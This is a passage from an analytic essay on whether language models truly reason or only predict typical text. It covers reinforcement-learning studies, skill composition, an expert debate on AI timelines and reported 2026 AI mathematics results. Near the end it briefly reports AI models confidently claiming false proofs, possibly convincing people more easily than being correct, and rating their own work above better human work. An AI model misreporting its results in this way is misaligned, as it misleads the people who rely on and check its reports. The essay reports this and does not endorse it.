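| None | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

The trained model was far better than its base model with one attempt but slightly worse with 256. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in other models, in programming and in problems that include pictures. Given many attempts at the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, one trained model solved 19, while its base model solved those 19 and four others. The researchers concluded that the training makes a model find solutions more efficiently but doesn't give it new ways of reasoning.

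A hypothetical example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves one problem 5% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time but never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the average rises from 3.5% to 45%. With 100 attempts, the base model would almost certainly solve the first problem and has an 87% chance of solving the second, for an average of 93%. The trained model averages 50% because it still can't solve the second problem.

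A model given many attempts can also succeed by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning traces that led to the base model's rare correct answers. For five of the six hard AIME problems they could judge, at least one trace was sound. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, because a solution has to pass a whole set of tests.

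Pass-at-k can hide a real improvement, too. Imagine that training raises a model's chance of getting each step right from 50% to 95%, and that a single wrong step spoils the answer:

| Steps in the problem | Before, one attempt | Before, 5,000 attempts | After, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 99% | 60% |
| 30 | one in a billion | 0.0005% | 21% |

Someone who tested only ten-step problems with 5,000 attempts would conclude that the model had learned nothing new from training. With thirty-step problems, the same change would look like a new ability. So when a base model matches the trained model after many attempts, we learn that it could already solve the problems occasionally, but not whether training changed how it solves them.

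If base models can write sound solutions to hard problems, even rarely, they have already learned a good deal from next-token prediction. Yue and colleagues noticed that the base model's correct traces were often long and revisited earlier steps, so a model can learn to try, check and start again without reinforcement learning. They also found that a small model solved more problems at every number of attempts after it learned to predict a stronger model's traces.

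Reinforcement learning has trouble teaching a model to solve problems that the base model almost never gets right. In Yue and colleagues' main comparisons, the model wrote eight attempts per problem during training. If it solves a problem once in a thousand tries, it has a 0.8% chance of getting at least one of the eight right, so there is usually no correct attempt to reinforce. But they trained fairly small models for a short time, and left open whether much more training would change the result.

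### Combining learned skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine old skills into a new one. They first taught a model to predict what various functions do to a string of letters. One function might move the first letter to the end, and another might replace each letter with the next in the alphabet. Applying them in that order changes "cab" to "abc" and then to "bcd". After reinforcement learning on combined functions, the model could handle combinations it had never seen, including ones longer than those in training. The skill also carried over to a different task once the model had learned that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data did not produce these abilities.

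Stored answers can't explain success on such problems. With 24 functions, there are 331,776 possible sequences of four, and each sequence can be applied to a huge number of strings.

*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* answers Yue and colleagues more directly. The researchers trained a transformer on simple rules for rewriting symbols, so they knew everything it had learned from. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. The model learned to solve new problems that, before reinforcement learning, it had rarely solved even with far more attempts. In this case, reinforcement learning did more than increase the frequency of solutions the model already produced often.

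Other experiments had less success. In *OMEGA* (2025), models became good at separate mathematical skills but mostly failed when a problem required two of them together. Their accuracy stayed near zero on problems that required a new strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved performance on chains of three to five algebra problems only if the model had already seen worked examples of two-problem chains. Without those examples, the model didn't improve at all, even though it could already solve each part.

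The rarity of correct attempts may explain much of the disagreement. Training can build on the occasional rewards a model gets when it combines two skills by chance, but a model that never combines them gets no reward. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation with string functions like Yuan and colleagues'. Reinforcement learning alone left accuracy on chains of four functions below 3%. After a warm-up on worked combinations, accuracy was about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. The warm-up was a form of next-token training, so next-token training can also teach a model to combine skills if the examples are suitable.

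Training on combined problems also helps larger models. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of ordinary problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. Training on these pairs raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69%, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 58% to 78%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that such training also improves the separate skills, but that practising them separately may not be enough for a model to learn to combine them.

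The difficulty of a problem depends on how its steps fit together as well as how many there are. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Trained models could handle more numbers than they had practised with, and expressions of shapes they hadn't seen. They learned balanced expressions such as (3 + 5) × (7 − 2) = 40 early, because these split into two small tasks. But they still struggled with expressions such as 7 − (5 − (3 − 2)) = 3, where each calculation sits inside the one to its left. A model writing this from left to right has to write the 7 and the 5 before the part that makes them the right choice.

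## What each account predicts for unfamiliar problems

The nested expressions that defeated Park and colleagues' models used familiar operations in a new arrangement. A problem can also be unfamiliar because it is longer than anything in training, or because it needs an idea that the training text doesn't contain. The two accounts differ in what they predict for each case, so it helps to have examples:

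- *Longer problems:* a model that has seen sums of up to 20 digits has to add two 40-digit numbers.
- *New combinations:* a model has to decode "fvk cyhf frira" from rot-13 and give the answer in base 9. The message is "six plus seven", and the answer is 14 (one nine and four). Each of the three skills is common in training text, but hardly anyone has written about using them together.
- *New ideas:* Georg Cantor showed that no list, even an endless one, contains every decimal between 0 and 1. Write a number whose first digit differs from the first digit of the first number on the list, whose second digit differs from the second digit of the second number, and so on, using only the digits 1 to 8. It differs from every number on the list. A model trained on text with no trace of this trick would have to come up with it.

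### Deriving the predictions

If the predictive account is right, accuracy on sums should drop soon after they exceed the lengths common in training, because there is no typical text to follow. A model should decode and solve the coded sum only if people have often written similar puzzles, even if it is good at each skill separately. It should find Cantor's trick only by luck.

The generative account's predictions depend on the range of problems the model's procedure works on. If a model adds column by column at any length, it should be as accurate on each column of a long sum as on each column of a short one. A model that gets 99% of 20-digit sums right should therefore get about 98% of 40-digit sums right (0.99 × 0.99). If it decodes, adds and converts with 95% accuracy at each step, and can pass each result to the next step, it should solve about 86% of coded sums (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95).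 The account makes no prediction about Cantor's trick, because being able to add doesn't help with proofs about infinite lists.

A procedure can produce a new idea if it is a search that tries ideas and checks them. Suppose an idea takes 12 unusual choices in a row, and the model gets each one right one time in ten. It needs about a trillion attempts if it can check only the finished idea, but only about 120 attempts at single choices if it can check each choice as it goes. So whether a search finds a new idea depends heavily on whether the model can recognize partial progress.

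Nadgir and colleagues' experiments suggest an intermediate position, in which models learn reusable steps that each depend on recent text. Such a model can handle longer problems if every step resembles the ones it learned. It can also handle new combinations of steps if each result suggests what to do next. It can reach a new idea only if the idea breaks down into known steps.

| | Predictive account | Reusable steps | Generative account |
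|---|---|---|---|
| Longer problems | Accuracy drops beyond common lengths | Works while each step looks familiar | Same error rate per step, within the procedure's range |
| New combinations | Works if similar combinations are common | Works if each result suggests the next step | Works about as often as all the parts succeed |
| New ideas | Fails, apart from luck | Works if the idea breaks down into known steps | No prediction, unless the procedure is a search |

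No single account's predictions fit all the evidence so far. Llama-3.2-1B failed at sums one or two digits longer than its training examples, while GPT-5 reliably kept a running total for over 2,000 steps. Some models have learned to combine skills after suitable training, but those tested in *OMEGA* in 2025 got almost nothing right when a problem needed a new strategy. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) lists a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis among recent AI results. If correct, such a proof would rule out any simple claim that models fail on unfamiliar problems, though it could still consist of known steps in a new combination.

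### Whether an imitator can beat the people it imitates

A popular argument holds that a model trained to predict human text can't do better work than people do. On this view, training brings the model's probabilities close to the mix of what different people would write, and the model writes by drawing from that mix. Its output would then be, on average, only as good as the average writer's, so the model couldn't beat the best writer.

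Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a version of this. They assumed that the model has unlimited data and that each of *k* experts is equally likely to have answered any given question. If R is the average quality of someone's answers, then

R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k ≤ R(best expert)

If three experts score 50, 60 and 70 on a test, a model that imitates one of them at random on each question scores 60 on average.

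The argument fails if the model doesn't draw from the mix unchanged. Developers often lower a setting called temperature, written τ, which makes likely choices more likely. It raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose 40% of chess players find the good move in some position, while 30% make one blunder and 30% another. A model that copies these proportions plays the good move 40% of the time, but at a temperature of 0.1 it does so 90% of the time. Lowering the temperature works like a vote among the players, which cancels out their mistakes as long as they make different ones.

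Zhang and colleagues tested this by training transformers of 50 million parameters on Lichess games. They excluded players rated above a set limit and gave the models only the moves and results, without the rules or a picture of the board. At a temperature close to zero, models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play above that limit. The researchers found that the stronger players' moves varied less in common positions, and suggest that a vote therefore had less to correct. Random mistakes may explain most of the difference between players rated 1000 and 1500, but they don't explain the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000.

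The predictive account can explain this result. The models beat the players they learned from by playing the most typical move, which was better than what any one of those players typically did. Zhang and colleagues warn that the effect is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add two more ways around the limit. They trained small language models on texts by simulated experts about fictional people and places. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes, favouring the most common answer was enough to bring a model to over 80% accuracy. But real people often share misconceptions, which this would reinforce. In another experiment, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts but mostly wrote about those. With enough experts, the model became almost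 perfectly accurate, because it learned each fact mainly from experts who knew it. This experiment drops the assumption that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. The result also fits the predictive account, since the correct answer is again the typical one.

Combining knowledge is a harder case for that account. Suppose one expert knows that Mara's teacher is Olen, and another knows that Olen was born in Tarsk. No expert in the training data knows both facts, so none can say where Mara's teacher was born. The researchers trained a model on single facts and on 80,000 two-step questions that one expert could answer alone. It correctly answered 34% of the questions that required two experts, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as naming the most common birthplace. When it wrote down the middle step ("Olen"), it got over 60% right. It also did better when it had seen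 more two-step examples. We would expect this if the model had learned reusable steps and needed practice joining them. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

Reinforcement learning on checked answers no longer trains a model to match the mix of reasoning in human writing. If the model happens to solve a problem in a way nobody has written down, training makes it more likely to do so again. Human work then no longer sets the limit, but the model still has to succeed sometimes, and a program has to be able to check whether it has.

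### Demski's ceilings

In 2025, Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen debated when AI will do almost anything better than people. A central question was whether models can go beyond human text. Demski at one point put the chance of AI that capable by 2030 at 60%. Benson-Tilsen put the chance that the work of companies such as OpenAI would lead to it by then at below 4%.

Demski began with a trend. GPT-1 wrote roughly like an elementary-school pupil in 2018, and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student in 2024, so it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would be no coincidence, because nearly all the data comes from people. Demski accepted that this defeated the argument as written, and put forward another about the highest level that each training method could reach:

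- *Next-token prediction* can at best reach the level of what people are able to write in large amounts.
- *Training on human preferences* can reach the level of what people recognize as better, even if they couldn't have written it themselves.
- *Reinforcement learning on checked answers* can go as far as programs can check, which may be well beyond human ability.

Demski expected this last kind of training, or improvements on it, to approach the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from what people already know. An "inductive closure" would add whatever one can infer from examples. Demski's evidence for this was an experiment in which models saw only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function and could sometimes write out its code. For example, a model shown that 2 gives 7 and 5 gives 13 might write 2x + 3.

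In mathematics, being limited to the deductive closure is much less restrictive than it sounds, because the closure includes every theorem that follows from the accepted axioms, even those whose proofs nobody could find without inventing a new concept. It therefore doesn't separate combining known ideas from having new ones. The useful measure is how much of the closure a model can reach in the attempts available to it, and a good new concept can extend that reach by making a proof far easier to find.

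Demski admitted that the models of the time were far below this ceiling. They explained textbook category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, flawlessly, but made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply it in a slightly new way. Their proofs of new theorems usually assumed what they were meant to prove. Demski suspected that training had biased the models too strongly toward giving an answer, which better training could fix. He also considered that they might be able to handle only problems that closely resembled their training text.

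### Having an idea and copying one

Benson-Tilsen thought the main question was where ideas come from, which the ceilings didn't address. A person can have an idea "originarily", by working it out, or can copy it. An originary idea doesn't need to be new to the world. For example, young children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then learn the word for it. In this view, language models get their concepts ready-made from human text. Benson-Tilsen interpreted the experiment with the unnamed function as a model attaching a name to something it already had.

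This distinction is easy to confuse with the one between the generative and predictive accounts. The pupil who divides 952 by 7 by rote is carrying out a real procedure, but one copied from a teacher. A language model could likewise use real procedures to add, solve equations and prove theorems, and have copied all of them. Evidence for the generative account therefore doesn't refute Benson-Tilsen.

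Some evidence counts against the strongest version of the claim. The clock network was trained only on sums and answers, so it can't have copied its method with rotating hands from human text. Benson-Tilsen grants that a whole training setup has slightly more of this ability than the finished model, but regards it as small and oddly shaped. Demski thought models were already a little creative and would become more so. He argued that to get better at proving theorems, a model will at some point have to invent new abstractions in its reasoning trace.

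### The missing update

Benson-Tilsen's most general argument is about what to conclude when a model does something impressive. We rightly become more confident that the model is intelligent, but we should also become less confident that the task required so much intelligence. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, an earlier essay by Benson-Tilsen, calls this the "missing update".

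A calculation shows that both changes are correct. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that writing good essays requires general intelligence, and a 10% chance that a certain program has it. Assume the program will write good essays if it has general intelligence or if good essays don't require it, and not otherwise. The chance that it writes good essays is 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.2) = 0.28. If it does write good essays, the chance that it has general intelligence rises from 10% to 36% (0.1 / 0.28), and the chance that good essays require general intelligence falls from 80% to 29% (0.08 / 0.28).

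The same calculation shows how the argument could weaken. If the program also succeeds at a second and a third task, and you had thought each of them equally likely to require general intelligence, the probability that the program has general intelligence rises to 74% and then 93%. This assumes that the tasks are independent. They may not be, according to the essay, because developers optimize models for tasks that are short, easy to score and well represented in the data. Someone who can talk fluently about category theory can usually also apply it in new situations, because people rarely learn to do one without the other. Models can learn to talk about it without learning to apply it, so we can't infer from their fluency that they understand it.

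Demski worried that this could become a "god-of-the-gaps" argument, in which creativity is always whatever AI can't do yet. If human knowledge means everything people have written down, even a calculator is creative when it multiplies two numbers nobody has multiplied before. Nothing a model does is creative if human knowledge is defined broadly enough. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains of a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics call each new achievement unsurprising and name another that would change their minds.

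Benson-Tilsen can partly answer this charge, having named in advance some things that language models would probably not do within a few years. These included coming up, unaided, with many mathematical concepts as interesting to mathematicians as those that people produce, doing insightful science alone, and matching the models of the time with 300 times less training data. The prediction about concepts is the most useful here because proving a theorem wouldn't refute it. A reader later asked whether AI solutions to some open problems had changed this view. Benson-Tilsen, who had not studied the results, answered "very little", and added that it would be surprising and alarming if mathematicians began to take many new concepts from models' reasoning and build on them.

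Others now draw the line in the same place. The mathematician Daniel Litt bet in 2025 against AI writing a paper worthy of a leading journal. In February 2026, when he already expected to lose, he asked whether a model could invent the notion of a scheme, a basic concept of modern geometry, in a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that he has since conceded. In *WHAT IS CREATIVITY?*, Aschieri distinguishes analytic intelligence, the ability to adapt and combine known concepts, from synthetic intelligence, the ability to make new concepts that are worthwhile in their own right. He finds analytic intelligence abundant in the latest models. His distinction is close to the one between new combinations and new ideas, and it is just as hard to apply to borderline cases, since most new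 concepts build on old ones.

### What the forecasts depend on

Benson-Tilsen's forecast depends on whether models originate or only copy. General intelligence probably requires several deep ideas about how minds work, and if models only copy, their successes are little evidence that researchers have found those ideas. Nobody knows how many are missing, so the forecast spans many decades. The earlier essay gives 2075 as a rough median.

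Demski's forecast depends less on it. The forecast includes two routes to powerful AI, and only one requires models to become more creative. On the other, models stay uncreative but can search everything people have written about AI and turn any of it into working code. A professor's plan that would have taken generations of graduate students 30 years might then take a few weeks. Demski gave this a 30% chance of letting people build strongly superhuman AI within a few more years. Benson-Tilsen agreed that such tools could speed up research, but doubted that they would much more than double its pace, because even a great thinker has only a few of the necessary ideas in a lifetime. They disagree here about whether the missing ideas are already in print, which experiments on language models can't settle.

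Demski expected spending on computing to stop growing at its current rate by about 2030, making superhuman AI less likely to arrive in any later year if it hasn't arrived by then. He gave larger training runs alone no more than a 10% chance of producing it by mid-2030. The rest of his forecast depended on companies finding one or two more changes as important as the training of reasoning models. After going through this step by step, he lowered his estimate for 2030 to about 30%, which still depended partly on his expectation that models would become more creative within a couple of years.

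One reader of the debate found Demski more persuasive overall and thought Benson-Tilsen had missed the strongest argument for long timelines, that models performed badly when acting on their own. At the time, Claude couldn't run a vending-machine business as well as a high-school student could. The reader would have changed sides if models could do realistic software tasks that take people more than 8 to 16 hours. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, models will succeed about half the time on software projects that would take a person years, if the projects are easy to check and need few new ideas.

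Forecasts more widely have changed this year for a similar mix of reasons. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* discusses seven developments, including the growth in AI companies' revenue, AI's role in building its successors, and AI's continued trouble running a business. Only one of the seven, a breakthrough in mathematics, bears directly on whether models can have new ideas.

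## The mathematics of 2026 and work that is hard to check

A model can't have memorized the solution to an open problem, so the mathematics of 2026 tests the two accounts better than most benchmarks do. A model may still have memorized every ingredient of a solution, but the details of the arguments show how much the models added to published work.

### Points one unit apart

In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its general-purpose reasoning models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced along a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found a better arrangement and conjectured that nobody could improve on it much. He thought that for any fixed power above 1, such as 1.01, the number of pairs would stay below *n* to that power once *n* was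 large enough. The model proved that some arrangements have more pairs than *n* to a fixed power above 1, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that the power can be 1.014.

Erdős's arrangement is a square grid, shrunk so that one well-chosen distance becomes 1. On a grid with spacing 1, a point has 16 others at distance √65, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7² and each sum gives eight directions. The number 65 is 5 × 13, and multiplying it by 17, the next prime that is one more than a multiple of 4, doubles the count to 32 points at distance √1,105. But the longer distance needs a grid with about 17 times as many points. The next doubling needs 29 times as many points, and the one after that 37 times as many. Because this multiple keeps rising, the number of pairs at distance 1 grows only slightly faster than *n*.

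The grid points correspond to the Gaussian integers, which are numbers *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole and *i* is the square root of −1. There are many richer number systems of this kind. OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and moved through a sequence of ever larger number systems, in which each of those primes splits into more and more factors. The number of directions then keeps multiplying at a cost that doesn't rise. Suppose, with invented figures, that each step up doubles the directions and multiplies the points by 1,000. The number of pairs is then roughly *n* to the power

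1 + log 2 / log 1,000 ≈ 1.1

however large *n* becomes. In most sequences of number systems this would fail, because the points become sparser as the systems grow. The model used infinite class field towers, a type of sequence in which they don't.

Nine mathematicians checked the proof and identified which of its ideas were new. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) report that number theorists already knew how to build the towers and had used them to design codes and pack spheres in many dimensions. A trick much like the one that produces the directions had also been published. The new idea was to let the number system grow without limit in a problem about the flat plane.

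Experts had good reason to miss this. Sawin explains that enlarging the grid inside any one number system gives exactly Erdős's old bound, so nothing suggests that the choice of system matters. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using systems of limited size. He had also thought of using larger and larger ones, but found them "very scary" to work with. Most people who worked on the problem also believed Erdős's conjecture and were trying to prove it.

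### The released reasoning

OpenAI published an abridged version of the model's reasoning trace, which Smithsonian Magazine describes as a "rewritten summary". According to one passage, extremal examples may need number systems of enormous degree, which might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples", and number fields "deserve a closer look". Arul Shankar, one of the nine, observed that most of the trace is a search for a counterexample. The model went through a wide range of ideas quickly, then worked out the proof methodically once it reached the crucial one.

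A model guided by what papers on this problem usually contain should have tried to prove the conjecture. But the summary is limited evidence, since it is a rewritten text and even a raw trace may not show how a model reached its answer. The proof is better evidence. To make its towers work, the model let ℓ primes behave irregularly, which caused a loss that grows roughly like e^(ℓ log ℓ). In return it could control about ℓ² other primes, each of which doubles a factor in the count of directions. For large ℓ the gain exceeds the loss, because ℓ² outgrows ℓ log ℓ. Alon and colleagues call this step "unnecessarily subtle", since a published theorem already supplies as many of these primes as needed. The model had used a weaker version of that theorem's argument and made up the difference with its own calculation. Approximate retrieval could explain where the argument came from, but the model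 still had to get the balance between ℓ² and ℓ log ℓ right for this particular problem.

*Stellar Colosseum*, a set of cooperating agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, later worked on the same problem for 15 rounds without internet access, carrying its failed attempts from each round into the next. According to *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), the system independently arrived at the central design of OpenAI's solution in its draft. Its developers chose the problem after hearing that AI had solved it, but the result makes it less likely that OpenAI's model succeeded by chance.

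### Permanents and determinants

The proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November settled a question about how much arithmetic a formula needs. The determinant of a 2 × 2 table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d* is *ad* − *bc*, and its permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a larger table, both add up one product for each way of choosing entries so that every row and every column has exactly one. The determinant gives half of these products a minus sign. A 20 × 20 table has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that computes the determinant in a few thousand operations, but the best known method for the permanent of an *n* × *n* table needs a number of operations that grows roughly like 2ⁿ.

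Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough for the permanent. VP is roughly the class of formulas for which a polynomial number is enough, and the permanent is among the hardest members of the larger class VNP. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations must be at least about

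2^(c (log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c (log n)^(1/3))

where *c* is a constant and the logarithm is to base 2. When *n* is 2⁸, the power of *n* is 2*c*, and when *n* is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ it is 10*c*. It keeps rising, so no fixed power of *n* is ever enough. OpenAI's proof, released later the same day, gives a slightly weaker bound.

Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives a first impression of how the proofs work. Both begin with a difficult "compression" step and end with diagonalization, the general name for Cantor's trick with the list of decimals. Diagonalization is well over a century old, so the new part is compressing the problem until diagonalization applies. Neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, the research programme mathematicians built to attack this question, though a model following the typical approach would probably have started there. According to a Chinese news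 report by 张 (2026), *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur thought the advance went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques. The report adds that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key points.

Neither company published its model's reasoning for this proof the way OpenAI did for the unit distance problem. But OpenAI's walkthroughs of the reasoning behind other results on permanents include failed approaches, such as a geometric argument that "lost control" of part of the problem. This looks like a search, with attempts, failures and changes of direction.

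Two other results are at least as famous. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) describes a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. Pagel (2026) recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that the proof came as four pages of text and 17 million lines of Lean. Because Alpöge took part, that proof is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone.

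### Plausible attempts and a checker

A defender of the predictive account could suggest that models write a great many plausible proofs and a checker keeps the few that happen to be right. OpenAI's October release lets us work out how good the attempts would have to be for this to work.

The model received about 4,000 open problems and solved or made progress on 372 of them (9.3%). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share of these 372 that it solved completely at 63%, or about 234 problems, which is 6% of the total. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average computing effort as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to 1 to 20 million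 tokens.

If writing out one attempt takes 20,000 tokens, the largest of these budgets pays for 1,000 attempts. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is correct and *N* the number of attempts. To succeed on 9.3% of problems, a model needs

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.093

Suppose also that a proof has 200 steps and one wrong step makes it invalid, so *p* is the accuracy per step raised to the 200th power.

| Attempts per problem | Chance that an attempt is correct | Accuracy per step |
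|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3% | 98.8% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 95.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 million | 92.2% |

Selecting the best of many attempts hardly lowers the accuracy needed at each step. Even with a million attempts, which would cost a thousand times the largest estimate, the model would have to get more than nine steps in ten right. If only half of the plausible-looking next steps were right, it would produce a correct proof about once in 10⁶⁰ attempts. The calculation treats all problems as equally hard, so the real accuracy was probably higher on the problems the model solved and lower on the others.

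A model needs far fewer attempts if it tests each step before going on, as with the twelve unusual choices in the previous section. But it is then searching, with the result of each test determining what it does next, rather than only writing plausible text for somebody else to sort. This is much closer to the generative account.

Timothy Gowers, another of the nine mathematicians, offers a different way to price a search. He measures the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it:

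difficulty ≈ 2ᵏ + t

Here *k* is the length of the hints in bits, and *t* is the time the expert needs after receiving them. Without hints, the expert can try all 2ᵏ possible combinations of hints, so a thousand attempts can replace about ten yes-or-no hints, such as "look for a counterexample". Gowers guessed that the unit distance proof needs only a short list of hints, so a solver could have found a good part of them through luck and persistence. Turning the hints into a proof, which is the work that *t* measures, still requires the ability to do the mathematics.

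It is easier to imagine AI finding a counterexample by luck than finding a proof that way. When Gowers first heard about the unit distance result, he misunderstood it as a proof of the conjecture and spent an evening adjusting his view of the world. He was relieved to learn that it was a disproof, because a computer might find a counterexample by trying lots of things. The later results don't support the idea that AI mostly succeeds by finding counterexamples. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months to early December, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. In the October release, the share was 21%.

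### The reply from recombination

Defenders of the predictive account can make a better case by accepting that the proofs are correct and that selection alone can't explain them. They can point out that a model was trained on far more mathematics than any person has read, and that developers rewarded it for steps that led to answers checked as correct. The model may therefore have learned which moves usually work in which situations. On this view, a proof is a new arrangement of familiar moves, and models do well in mathematics because a program can mark the results.

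There are good reasons to think this. An essay from the Mathematical Association of America argues that the unit distance model used strategies people had already explored, and succeeded because it assumed Erdős was wrong and kept going. One of the October papers proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Roman Sauer, quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognized one of his favourite tricks in the solutions to two October problems that "could not be farther apart", but still called the solutions "deeply creative".

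Another October result takes an old idea further. It concerns how many colours are needed to colour the whole plane so that no two points one unit apart match. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey used an arrangement of 1,581 points to prove that four are not enough, and OpenAI's model has now proved that five are not enough either. The model's proof shows that if any five-colouring exists, then so does one of a well-behaved kind, called weak measurable, and that no colouring of this kind exists. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, had assumed that the model instead searched for a bigger arrangement of points. Mathematicians had studied measurable colourings before, but only to rule out colourings that were already well behaved.

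This work is hard even if it only recombines known techniques. If a model knows 10,000 techniques, it can choose three of them in about 170 billion ways, but the computing budget allows at most a thousand full attempts. A large memory supplies the techniques, but something else has to pick the combination that fits. Mathematicians mostly combine known ideas too, a point Gasarch (2026) makes sarcastically in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* by saying that AI merely combines known ideas and writes them up badly, whereas most mathematicians have new ideas and write them up well.

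The defender also has to explain why the familiar moves were correct in an unfamiliar problem. A sentence such as "since the degree is unbounded, we may choose ℓ large enough" is typical of mathematical writing even when it is false in the proof at hand. A model has to keep track of what it has established so far to get 98.8% of such steps right on problems that nobody has solved. The defender can't include all of those established results in the definition of typical text, because "typical" would then just mean "correct".

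### What the proofs refute

These results refute one version of the predictive account, which holds that a model succeeds only where solutions to very similar problems are common. They also refute the old argument that errors must accumulate until a long piece of reasoning fails. At least in the unit distance case, the model was not limited to what most people writing about the problem believed.

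The proofs are compatible with a narrower version of the view that models predict what reasoning looks like. In this version, models reason well with steps that training has made reliable, and fall back on what usually gets written where nothing has rewarded correct steps. It agrees with the generative account about much of mathematics but disagrees about all work without a checker. The proofs also don't show what the models do internally, or whether they can invent concepts that other mathematicians adopt. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) credits the October papers with "clever new ideas" and expects people to find many uses for these ideas once they understand them, which will take time.

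Some mathematicians have named P versus NP as a harder test. The problem is whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, had given up predicting what AI would prove next, but still believed that P versus NP requires new techniques that AI won't find on its own. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advised readers not to expect P versus NP to be solved soon, though Aaronson wouldn't rule out a proof within days.

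On roughly 3,600 problems, the October model produced nothing that OpenAI thought worth releasing. We don't know how often it reported that it was stuck on these problems and how often it wrote a confident false proof. Knowing this would help to separate the model's own judgment from the checker's. If it usually reported that it was stuck, it could tell a proof from something that looks like one, but if it usually wrote a false proof, it needed people or Lean to find the good ones. Melanie Matchett Wood made a similar point in May when she said that the unit distance result doesn't show all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. She thinks it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one.

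### Work without a quick check

The proof of October's weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis is 199 pages long, but the theorem's formal statement in Lean is only nine lines. Lean checks the proof, so a reader needs to study only those nine lines to know whether the theorem holds. A report on the economics of data centres can't be checked this way. Someone has to read it to judge whether it is good, and a weak report can look just like a strong one.

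Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that no model met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Against the employee standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

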